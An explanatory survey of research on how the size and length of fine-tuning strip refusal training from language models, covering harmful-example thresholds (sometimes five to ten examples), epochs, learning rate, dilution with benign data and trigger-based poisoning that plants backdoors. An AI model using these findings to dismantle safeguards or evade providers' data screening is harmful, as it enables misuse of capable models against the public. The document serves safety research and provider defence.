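# How dataset size and training length affect the removal of safety training from language models

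## The quantities involved: examples, epochs, learning rate, refusal and capability

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering customers' questions in a house style. It can also undo some of the developer's training, including the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. How much of that habit and of its general ability the model loses depends on the content of the examples and the amount of training.

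A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests for, say, working malware. Developers train it to do both afterwards. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, using examples and ratings that reward refusal. It changes the same weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model) that store everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights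 can also change what the model refuses.

Fine-tuning changes them by the same means. Each example holds a prompt and a target response, and training makes the target more probable given the prompt. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

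Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), aᵢ is the target response, and p is the probability the changed model gives to that response. The expression is the same for harmful fine-tuning, where the targets comply with harmful requests, and benign fine-tuning, where they are ordinary answers to ordinary tasks. Either can cause safety removal, the loss of the model's trained refusal.

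### Who can fine-tune a model

Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights and fine-tune them. The person who does so chooses the data and every training setting, and the developer cannot inspect or stop the work. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TamperBench*, a framework for testing how well safeguards survive such changes, that only protections built in before release can help. The person fine-tuning the model doesn't need to own the hardware either. Thinking Machines Lab rents out training on open-weight models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and customers keep control of their data and training loop, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

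The other route is a fine-tuning service for a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains the model on it and gives the customer access to the result. The provider can screen the file and restrict the settings. When Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way in 2023, they could control only the number of passes over the data. Some services allow more control. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes three adjustable settings. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the models that customers can fine-tune, including Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several Llamas.

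*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers as the 2023 study, argued that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models close to that of open ones, and that regulators should put less weight on the distinction. That argument will soon no longer apply to OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, which closed to new customers on 7 May 2026. Existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, though models they have already tuned will run until the underlying models retire. Experiments on OpenAI's service therefore describe a form of access that is about to end. Experiments on open-weight models will not become outdated in this way, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

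### The size of a dose

Dose is a convenient name for the amount of fine-tuning a model receives. Four numbers describe it: examples, epochs, gradient steps and learning rate.

An example, in this setting, is one prompt with its target response. Training software does not usually take in the whole dataset at once. It works through it in batches, and the batch size is the number of examples in each. For every batch the software computes a gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and relative amount of change that would make the targets more probable. It then changes the weights once. That single update is a gradient step. An epoch is one pass over the entire dataset, so that the model has processed each example once. From these definitions it follows that

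steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

with a little rounding where the last batch is not full. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates the relation with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which make 20 steps per epoch. Cut the batch to 10 and the same data make 100 steps.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight, so doubling the rate doubles the move. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient, which makes this proportion only rough over a whole run. Rates for language models are small. For example, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.00002, for benign fine-tuning of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. Commercial services often hide the rate and let users set a multiplier on a recommended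 value, as Google Cloud does.

In the 2023 study, five training steps on harmful examples reduced Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusal far more than about 406 steps on benign ones. The smallest harmful run used ten examples in one batch for five epochs (10 × 5 ÷ 10 = 5 steps). The benign run used Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, for one epoch in batches of 128 (52,000 × 1 ÷ 128 ≈ 406 steps). The benign run was about eighty times larger by steps and about a thousand times larger by examples processed, counting repeats (52,000 against 50).

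So the number of training steps alone does not determine how much a run weakens refusal. Training a model to comply with harmful requests directly opposes its safety training, while training it to write better recipes or summaries affects refusal only incidentally. The two runs also used different learning rates, which change the size of each step, so content may not account for all of the difference between them. Steps can also cancel each other out. A varied dataset pulls the weights in many directions, so four hundred steps may leave them closer to where they began than a few steps in the same direction. Even "ten examples" is an imprecise quantity, since one example may be a single line and another several pages.

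Legitimate customers also fine-tune models on small datasets. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples per file and recommends starting with fifty. A provider that rejected all small datasets to block harmful ones would therefore turn away much of its legitimate business.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. For a large model this is expensive, because the training software has to hold a gradient and further bookkeeping for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, avoids most of that cost. A language model consists largely of big matrices, rectangular tables of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are all that training may alter:

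W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and it limits how complicated the change can be. With r = 1, every row of BA is a multiple of one row, and with r = 16, every row is a mixture of the same sixteen rows. B starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the original. A fixed scaling factor on BA works much like a second learning rate.

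Full fine-tuning of a matrix with d = k = 4,096 trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8 per cent as many. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same dimensions to illustrate the method. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W, and the merged model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

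Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is of low rank. For some of their tasks on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, where the full matrix allowed 12,288. Whether removing refusal also requires only a low-rank change is a separate question, and an important one because people with modest hardware usually fine-tune with LoRA. Published descriptions of the amount of training should include the rank and the matrices adapted, because a hundred steps of LoRA is a different intervention from a hundred steps of full fine-tuning.

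### Refusal, harmfulness and capability

Researchers measure safety removal by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The refusal rate is the share of these requests the model declines. When the model does not decline, the rate does not distinguish between dangerous instructions and nonsense.

Harmfulness measures are meant to capture the difference. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness score is the average grade, and their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, whose automated grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. These measures cannot be converted into one another. A harmfulness rate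 of 50 per cent does not imply a refusal rate of 50 per cent, because an evasive or useless answer counts towards neither. A StrongREJECT average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers scored 1 and the rest 0, or that every answer scored 0.5. Automated graders also make mistakes, some of them systematic.

Capability loss is the fall in general benchmark scores between the original and the fine-tuned model. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly:

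- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more problems that need several steps of reasoning.
- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in arithmetic, of which 1,319 serve as the test. The model has to work out a number and cannot pick from a list.

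The choice of benchmark affects the size of the measured loss. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on MMLU, so a model that falls from 50 to 30 per cent has lost about 20 of the 25 points it had above chance. On GSM8K, where guessing scores close to zero, the same fall would be about 20 of 50 points. Papers also differ over whether a "10 per cent" loss means ten points or a tenth of the original score. Hossain and colleagues use the second meaning, so a fall from 50 to 45 reaches the limit. They score MMLU-Pro on a sample of 560 questions, which gives a result near 50 per cent a standard error of about two points and makes very small losses hard to distinguish from none.

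A single benchmark can also miss damage to other capabilities. In the TamperBench experiments, when MMLU-Pro fell by a tenth or more, tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. This is decent evidence that MMLU-Pro can stand in for the other tests, though with an appreciable minority of exceptions. To measure what models forget during benign fine-tuning, Biderman and colleagues average three tests of common sense and elementary science. They use GSM8K instead to measure what a model gains from training on mathematics. A GSM8K score therefore shows collateral damage only when the fine-tuning data is unrelated to arithmetic.

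### Why the two losses belong together

Someone who removes refusal from a model in order to misuse it usually wants the model to stay competent. If removing refusal always damaged general ability, the damage would itself limit misuse, because the model would answer dangerous questions badly and the attacker might do no better than with a weaker model that never had safeguards. If refusal can be removed without that damage, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as screening the data that customers upload, leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, or withholding the weights of the most capable models.

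Hossain and colleagues build this reasoning into their definition of a successful attack, which requires that harmful compliance rise while general capability largely survives. They found that without the second condition, a search for the most harmful result can select models that look dangerous on refusal measures but have lost much of their ability to help anyone do harm. They allow that some attacks need not meet this condition. Abusive messages and crude propaganda require little capability, so even a fairly large loss would not deter people who want to produce them. Any protection from capability loss therefore applies mainly to misuse that needs expertise.

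The claim that removing refusal damages capability would have to hold for every amount of fine-tuning an attacker might choose. Heavy fine-tuning may well ruin a model, but an attacker can stop early, and an average over many runs does not establish the claim if some runs avoid the damage. The test is whether any amount of fine-tuning removes most refusal while keeping capability loss within a stated bound. The claim must specify that bound, because such an amount may exist when a 10 per cent loss is permitted but not when the limit is 1 per cent.

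For the customer with no bad intent, capability loss is useful as a warning. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and does not notice that it has worn away. This developer tests whether the tutor teaches well. Those tests would reveal a problem if the model lost ability along with refusal, but if refusal can fall alone, the tutor passes and only a separate test with harmful requests would reveal the loss.

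## Experiments that vary the number of harmful examples

To find out how much harmful data it takes to remove refusal, researchers fine-tune copies of the same model on datasets of different sizes, then test each copy on the same kinds of request. In two studies from 2023 and one from October 2026, most of the refusal disappears within the first fifty harmful examples, and on some models within the first five or ten. Adding more examples after that makes little difference to refusal.

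### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, for five epochs each time. None of their 330 test requests appeared in the training data. The table gives the harmfulness rate, the share of answers graded 5 out of 5.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
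| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Ten examples caused almost all the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training and cost less than 20 cents. The dip at fifty examples amounts to six answers out of 330, too few to interpret. Llama-2-7b-Chat kept more of its tendency to refuse at ten examples, where its average grade was 3.58. Half the answers scored 5, so the other half must have averaged about 2.2, which means many of them were still refusals or close to it. The number of answers with the top grade rose by 100 between ten and fifty examples, then fell by one between fifty and a hundred.

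OpenAI's service let users choose only the number of epochs, so ten examples may have trained GPT-3.5 Turbo more heavily than ten examples trained Llama. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo had weaker safety training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tested a wider range of dataset sizes on a larger model. They trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on 50, 100, 500 or 2,000 harmful examples and measured its violation rate, the share of 200 test questions that it answered when it should have refused. The rate was 0 per cent before training, 93.0 per cent after 50 examples, 99.5 per cent after 100, and 100 per cent after 500 and 2,000. The test questions covered three kinds of misuse that were absent from the training data, so the model had not just memorised which questions to answer. Across this model and seven other chat models, violation rates ranged from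 0 to 25.5 per cent before training and from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent after training on 100 examples.

Part of this plateau arises because a violation rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A separate score for the harmfulness of the answers kept rising as the dataset grew. The datasets also differ in more than size, because the researchers checked and corrected only the 100-example set by hand.

Yang and colleagues also measured how training on 100 harmful examples affected general ability. The six benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, and tests of reasoning, reading comprehension, common sense and multilingual question answering. The average score went from 55.8 to 55.1 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 47.2 to 47.3 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across all eight models, the change ranged from a fall of 1.0 point to a rise of 2.6. The researchers suggest that safety training had lowered some of the scores.

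Some individual scores changed more than the averages. On the 7B model, a 4.7-point rise in reading comprehension offset falls on four of the other five tests. Arithmetic scores fell fairly consistently, with GSM8K down on at least six of the eight models, by as much as 3.0 points. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, it fell from 43.1 to 40.6. These losses are still small compared with the loss of refusal. The 0.7-point fall in the 13B average is 1.3 per cent of the original score, which is within a 2 per cent limit on capability loss but over a 1 per cent limit.

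For the other dataset sizes, Yang and colleagues report only one test of this kind, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The score falls as the dataset grows, but they show this only as a curve, without printed values. They describe the curve in the text as a result for different numbers of epochs, but in the caption as a result for different data sizes. The axis supports the caption. Its label refers to the number of instances on a log scale, and it runs to about 8, which fits the largest dataset, since the natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6. If the axis showed epochs, 8 would mean roughly 3,000 passes over the data, but the 100-example run on this model used 15.

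Training on more than a hundred examples therefore removed little more refusal, because little was left, but it did make the model less truthful. It is debatable how much of that drop counts as capability loss. Safety training also teaches models to be careful about dubious claims, so some of the drop may come from losing that caution rather than knowledge.

### Thresholds on six newer models

The 2023 models are out of date, and neither study used fewer than ten examples. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune six open-weight models from 2024 on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 harmful examples. They trained each model on each number of examples with three random seeds, for a total of 90 runs. The seed determined which harmful examples the model received, their order, the initial values of the LoRA matrices and the test requests. Repetition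 is important with so few examples because the results can depend heavily on which ones are chosen.

An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with one of a fixed list of refusal phrases and read as fluent text. By this measure all six models refused at least 91 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The researchers left out a Mistral model that refused only 16 to 18 per cent to begin with, since there was almost nothing to remove. Their main interest was in where inside the network refusal breaks down and whether freezing those layers protects it, and for that they needed runs in which refusal had clearly collapsed. They set the line at a refusal rate of 20 per cent or lower. An appendix records which runs crossed it:

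| Model | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25, 50 and 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 9 |

Half of the 36 runs with five or ten examples crossed the threshold, as did all 54 runs with more examples. In a related set of runs with 100 examples, the refusal rate was between 0 and 6 per cent for every model, and a safety classifier rated 84 to 98 per cent of the answers unsafe. The curve therefore falls steeply and then levels off, as it did in 2023, but the fall comes at a different number of examples for each model.

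Model size does not explain the differences. The two models that lost their refusal behavior at five examples have eight and nine billion parameters, the two that needed the most examples have seven and eight billion, and the two largest fall in between. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO start from the same pretrained Llama weights, but Meta did the later training for the first and the Allen Institute for AI did it for the second. The first lost its refusal behavior at five examples and the second at twenty-five, which suggests that what developers do after pretraining can change the threshold by roughly a factor of five. Twenty-five examples is still a very small dataset, though, so a developer could not rely on that margin for protection.

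The thresholds are also less exact than the table suggests. In a separate set of training runs, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct's refusal rate stayed above the line at both five and ten examples, but in the main series four of its six runs at those sizes fell below it. The researchers tested each main run on 40 requests, so a model crossed the line if it refused eight of them but not if it refused nine. The table also doesn't show how far refusal fell in the runs that stayed above the line, so "0 of 3" could describe a model that still refused nearly everything or one that had lost half its refusals.

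Unlike Yang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues give no general benchmark scores for these runs. They found that the attacked models refused almost no harmless requests that sound dangerous, but this result does not show whether a model that stops refusing harmful requests after five examples loses less of its general ability than one that needs twenty-five.

### Training on a single example

Fewer than five examples can be enough to remove safety training. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on one prompt removed safety behaviour from fifteen open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters while largely preserving their usefulness. However, the training took more than one gradient step, so the number of prompts understates how much training the models received.

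Very small datasets can also restore a model's safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a method for repairing models after harmful fine-tuning by training them on one example of a refusal. The researchers tried it on models fine-tuned on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. They also had several models write the refusal, and the choice of model changed the rate of harmful answers by only one or two percentage points. For GPT-4.1, they had to use ten examples, OpenAI's minimum.

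If one example can restore refusal, harmful fine-tuning has probably not erased whatever the model needs to refuse. This also makes it less surprising that a few harmful examples can stop a model from refusing. Teaching a model a new subject takes a lot of data, but a few examples may be enough to shift it between two ways of responding that it already has.

### More examples also means more steps

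In the Qi and Lee series, models given larger datasets also trained for longer. If epochs and batch size stay the same, ten times the examples means ten times the steps. The Llama runs by Qi and colleagues took 5, 25 and 50 steps. Those by Lee and colleagues ranged from a handful of steps with the fewest examples to about 75 with the most. The harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 50.0 to 80.3 per cent with forty more examples and twenty more steps, and either could have caused the rise.

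Filtering most of the harmful examples out of the training data gives real protection if refusal falls because the model sees many different ones. But if the drop depends on the number of training steps, a few examples that the filter misses could do the same damage when the training run repeats them often enough.

An experiment could separate the two by varying them independently. With the batch size of ten that Qi and colleagues used on Llama, it would need four kinds of run, of which they carried out two:

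| | 5 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 different examples | 5 epochs: 50.0% | 25 epochs: no result |
| 50 different examples | 1 epoch: no result | 5 epochs: 80.3% |

If ten examples over 25 epochs also produced a harmfulness rate near 80 per cent, the number of training steps would explain the rise, whereas if fifty examples in a single epoch did so, the variety of examples would explain it. Intermediate results would mean that both contribute. Runs of the same length would need the same learning-rate schedule, since many schedules lower the learning rate during training, and the ten-example runs would need to be repeated with several random draws of examples. Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs with 100 examples and found little effect, but the harmfulness rate has already levelled off at that size, so the result cannot be assumed to hold for ten.

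In the series by Yang and colleagues, the comparison between 50 and 100 examples can't settle much. Their reported batch size is larger than 100, so both datasets should take one step per epoch. If the number of epochs also stayed the same, the violation rate would have risen from 93.0 to 99.5 per cent without any extra steps. However, the paper's training curves run to between 100 and 200 steps, which is hard to reconcile with that batch size, and the comparison also relies on hand-corrected data.

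Research on data poisoning provides better evidence that the number of training steps matters in its own right. In data poisoning, an attacker slips examples into a training set to teach the model a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments that resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch languages when it met the trigger. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and that putting more poisoned examples in each batch spreads the same number of examples over fewer steps.

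They left this for further work, and switching languages is very different from refusing harmful requests. But if the hypothesis also holds for safety removal, the number of training steps that contain harmful material would be a better measure of the dose than the number of harmful examples.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Customers who fine-tune a model for legitimate purposes may have a few harmful examples in a large file, by accident or because someone put them there. Providers need to know whether the benign examples weaken the effect of the harmful ones. If h of a file's n examples are harmful, the harmful share is h/n, and for a fixed batch size and number of epochs, the number of training steps is proportional to n. Any two of the harmful count, the harmful share and the number of steps therefore determine the third. An experiment that lowers the share while keeping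 the count constant has to add steps, and one that keeps the steps constant has to change the count and the share together. This may partly explain why studies have reached different conclusions.

The strongest evidence that the number of harmful examples matters more than their proportion comes from the same poisoning study. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different numbers of poisoned examples, which taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. These were mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples. How often the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in harmless data made little difference. The results were the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, because the training data also included such requests followed by refusals. The finding is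 therefore limited to compliance that depends on a trigger and does not directly show how general refusal disappears.

In a smaller experiment on general refusal, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five harmful examples mixed with 95 from an ordinary task. The refusal rate fell to between 0 and 10 per cent, compared with between 0 and 5 per cent after training on five harmful examples alone, so the ordinary examples gave practically no protection. One possible reason is that shuffling spreads the harmful examples across different batches, so more training steps include one than when all five are trained together. Ordinary data can also slightly weaken refusal by itself.

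Diluting harmful examples with harmless ones seems to protect safety training much better in other experiments. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and varied how many of the 1,000 were harmful. The harmful score (higher is worse) was 2.2 with no harmful examples, 16.2 with 100, 57.3 with 300 and 71.3 with 500. The total stayed at 1,000, so longer training cannot explain the increase. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 41.1 to 37.1 per cent over the same range, though the set with 500 harmful examples also had half as many arithmetic problems.

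A hundred harmful examples had less effect here than five had in the mixed runs by Lee and colleagues. The choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference, since their safety classifier rated 78 to 94 per cent of the answers unsafe even with five harmful examples in a hundred. The two studies also used different versions of Llama, different ordinary tasks and different training settings, and nobody has yet worked out which of these is responsible. A threshold of five or twenty-five examples is therefore specific to a training setup as well as to a model.

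*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using examples that weaken refusal without being overtly harmful. The researchers again kept the total at 1,000 examples and the amount of training constant. A small share of these examples produced small or unstable changes. When they made up most of the dataset, the loss of safety was large and lasted through the later stages of training. Milder examples may be easier to dilute than explicit ones, but because the total was fixed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share.

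The effect of harmful examples also depends on what else is in the dataset. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with the number of harmful examples fixed at 100 and added examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. The harmfulness rate fell from 91.8 per cent with no refusals to 72.1 per cent with 10, 26.4 per cent with 50 and 23.0 per cent with 100. Most of the reduction came from the first 50 refusals, but even with 100 the rate remained far above the model's original 1.8 per cent.

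A limit on the percentage of harmful examples is therefore a poor safeguard by itself for a provider that screens uploaded files. A limit of 1 per cent would allow 1,000 harmful examples in a file of 100,000, which is forty times the highest threshold Lee and colleagues found. Ordinary data might offset some of the effect, but a provider can't count on this because the published results disagree too much about how well it works.

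## Experiments that vary epochs, learning rate and batch size

Someone training a model on a fixed set of examples still chooses the number of epochs, the learning rate and the batch size. On ordinary data, the learning rate has the clearest effect, and raising it usually makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Results for epochs conflict. In several experiments, harmful answers become more common early in training and then less common, either because the model has started refusing again or because it has become too damaged to answer.

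### Repeating the same harmful examples

Qi and colleagues found that the number of epochs made little difference in their 100-example runs, which had already removed most of the model's refusals. They also varied the number of epochs on a set of ten examples they wrote, which contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. The table gives the harmfulness rate.

| Model | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
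|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for three epochs had little effect on its refusals, but ten epochs on the same examples removed most of them. For Llama, the effect had levelled off by five epochs. Repeating examples can therefore substitute for using more varied ones, at least with data of this kind and while the model still refuses some requests.

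### Learning rate and batch size on ordinary data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the benign Alpaca dataset for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. The model's harmfulness rate before training was 0.3 per cent. The table includes the approximate number of steps.

| Batch size | Steps | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,250 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
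| 32 | 1,625 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 813 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 406 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Batch size had a weaker effect, with no visible difference between 64 and 128, where the results differed by one answer out of 330 at one learning rate and nine at the other. The effect of batch size is also hard to interpret, because a batch of 16 gives eight times as many steps as a batch of 128 and also makes each gradient noisier by averaging over fewer examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that large, unstable updates move the model further from its safety training.

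The table gives some support for that. If only the sum of the step sizes mattered, 3,250 steps at the lower rate should have done about three times as much damage as 406 steps at the higher one (3,250 × 2 = 6,500, against 406 × 5 = 2,030). They did less, 23.6 per cent against 34.2 per cent. Perhaps many small steps partly correct one another while a few large ones overshoot. This is weak evidence, because each cell in the table comes from a single run.

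In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. They used LoRA to train Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for one epoch on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation. The higher rate reduced refusal substantially more in all three models on most of the tasks. It also generally gave higher task accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy will tend to choose it.

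At the higher learning rate, Llama gave unsafe answers to an average of 20.2 per cent of harmful requests, according to a safety classifier. The figure ranged from 14.0 per cent after training on translation to 31.0 per cent after training on GSM8K. Mistral averaged 78.8 per cent, but it was less safe to begin with. Before any fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to 65.5 per cent of requests on one of the three test sets, against 12.8 per cent for Llama and 9.5 per cent for Qwen. Its safety declined a good deal further even at the lower rate. An earlier study concluded that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by training on a narrow task. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the study used safer models and cautious learning rates.

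The same change of settings can affect two models very differently. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, which they had translated from English into eight other languages. In a side experiment they compared two values of LoRA's scaling factor, one four times the other, which is much like comparing two learning rates. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model carried out. After training on the English examples, Gemma-3-1B's share rose from 30.2 per cent to 44.1 per cent at the lower setting and 65.5 per cent at the higher. Llama-3.2-1B's share rose from 34.5 per cent to 35.0 per cent and 38.4 per cent. Moving from the lower setting to the higher therefore added 21 points for Gemma and three for Llama, so no single value is likely to be safe for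 every model.

The training data also affect how much refusal a model loses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two public instruction datasets, once with the supplied answers and once with the model's own. Under the same settings, the model lost far less refusal when trained on its own answers. A likely reason is that a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so the gradients stay small and training changes the model little.

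### Five epochs, with different results

In the Alpaca runs by Qi and colleagues, training for more epochs did not make the models more harmful. Llama's harmfulness rate was 16.1, 16.7 and 13.0 per cent after one, three and five epochs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 31.8, 27.3 and 23.0 per cent. Llama's drop between three and five epochs is a difference of twelve answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's decline is steadier and larger.

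Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much bigger experiment, reported in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that researchers often choose their settings arbitrarily, and that a safety result means more when it comes from a model somebody would use. They therefore picked four datasets with answers that a program can check: GSM8K, ARC (school science with one-letter answers), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and a set of science questions with worked reasoning. They also included Alpaca for comparison with older work. On each dataset, they trained two Llama and two Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with four LoRA configurations. After each of five epochs, they measured accuracy on the task and tested the model on 1,840 harmful requests.

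Harmfulness generally rose in the first and second epochs and then declined. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qwen-3-4B, which had given harmful answers to 27.0 per cent of the requests before fine-tuning, ended up safer than it started. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended up more harmful on average. Accuracy on the task kept rising for nearly every model and dataset, so a developer would usually choose the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

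These curves do not quite show what would happen if a developer planned a shorter run. Vishnubhotla and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily throughout training. After the first of five epochs the rate is still high, whereas a run planned for one epoch would have ended with it close to zero. Some of the late improvement may come from the lower learning rate, so a planned one-epoch run might be safer than the first point on a five-epoch curve.

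Fraser and colleagues found no late decline. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions, for five epochs with five random seeds each. In all four combinations, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out either kept rising or stayed at its new, higher level. This partly agrees with the larger study, in which Llama-3.2-1B was also the exception. Both studies used LoRA, but Fraser and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate and about 230 steps per epoch, compared with 800 or more in the Alpaca runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. If harmfulness peaks and then declines, the lighter training may have ended before the peak. Fraser and colleagues also measured compliance, which does not always rise and fall with harmfulness.

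In the multilingual study, going from one epoch to three rarely changed the results much on English requests, but it made several models less compliant with requests in the language of the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also tried five epochs in a limited set of runs. Compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, which they take as a sign that the models had collapsed. Five epochs on 1,000 examples is much less training than five epochs on GSM8K's 7,473, so the number of epochs alone cannot explain why these models did so much worse. Hawkins and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so the steps did not get smaller at the end of training. With their scaling factor, the rate was in effect about twice the starting rate in the Vishnubhotla runs. Their models also trained repeatedly on the same few examples.

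### How much refusal better settings preserve

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the loss of refusal from fine-tuning on ordinary data is avoidable. They started from settings like those Qi and colleagues had used and varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each step and so works like a larger batch. Models learn more slowly with gentler settings, so they gave those runs more epochs. Otherwise, a run with a low learning rate would look safe only because the model had learned little.

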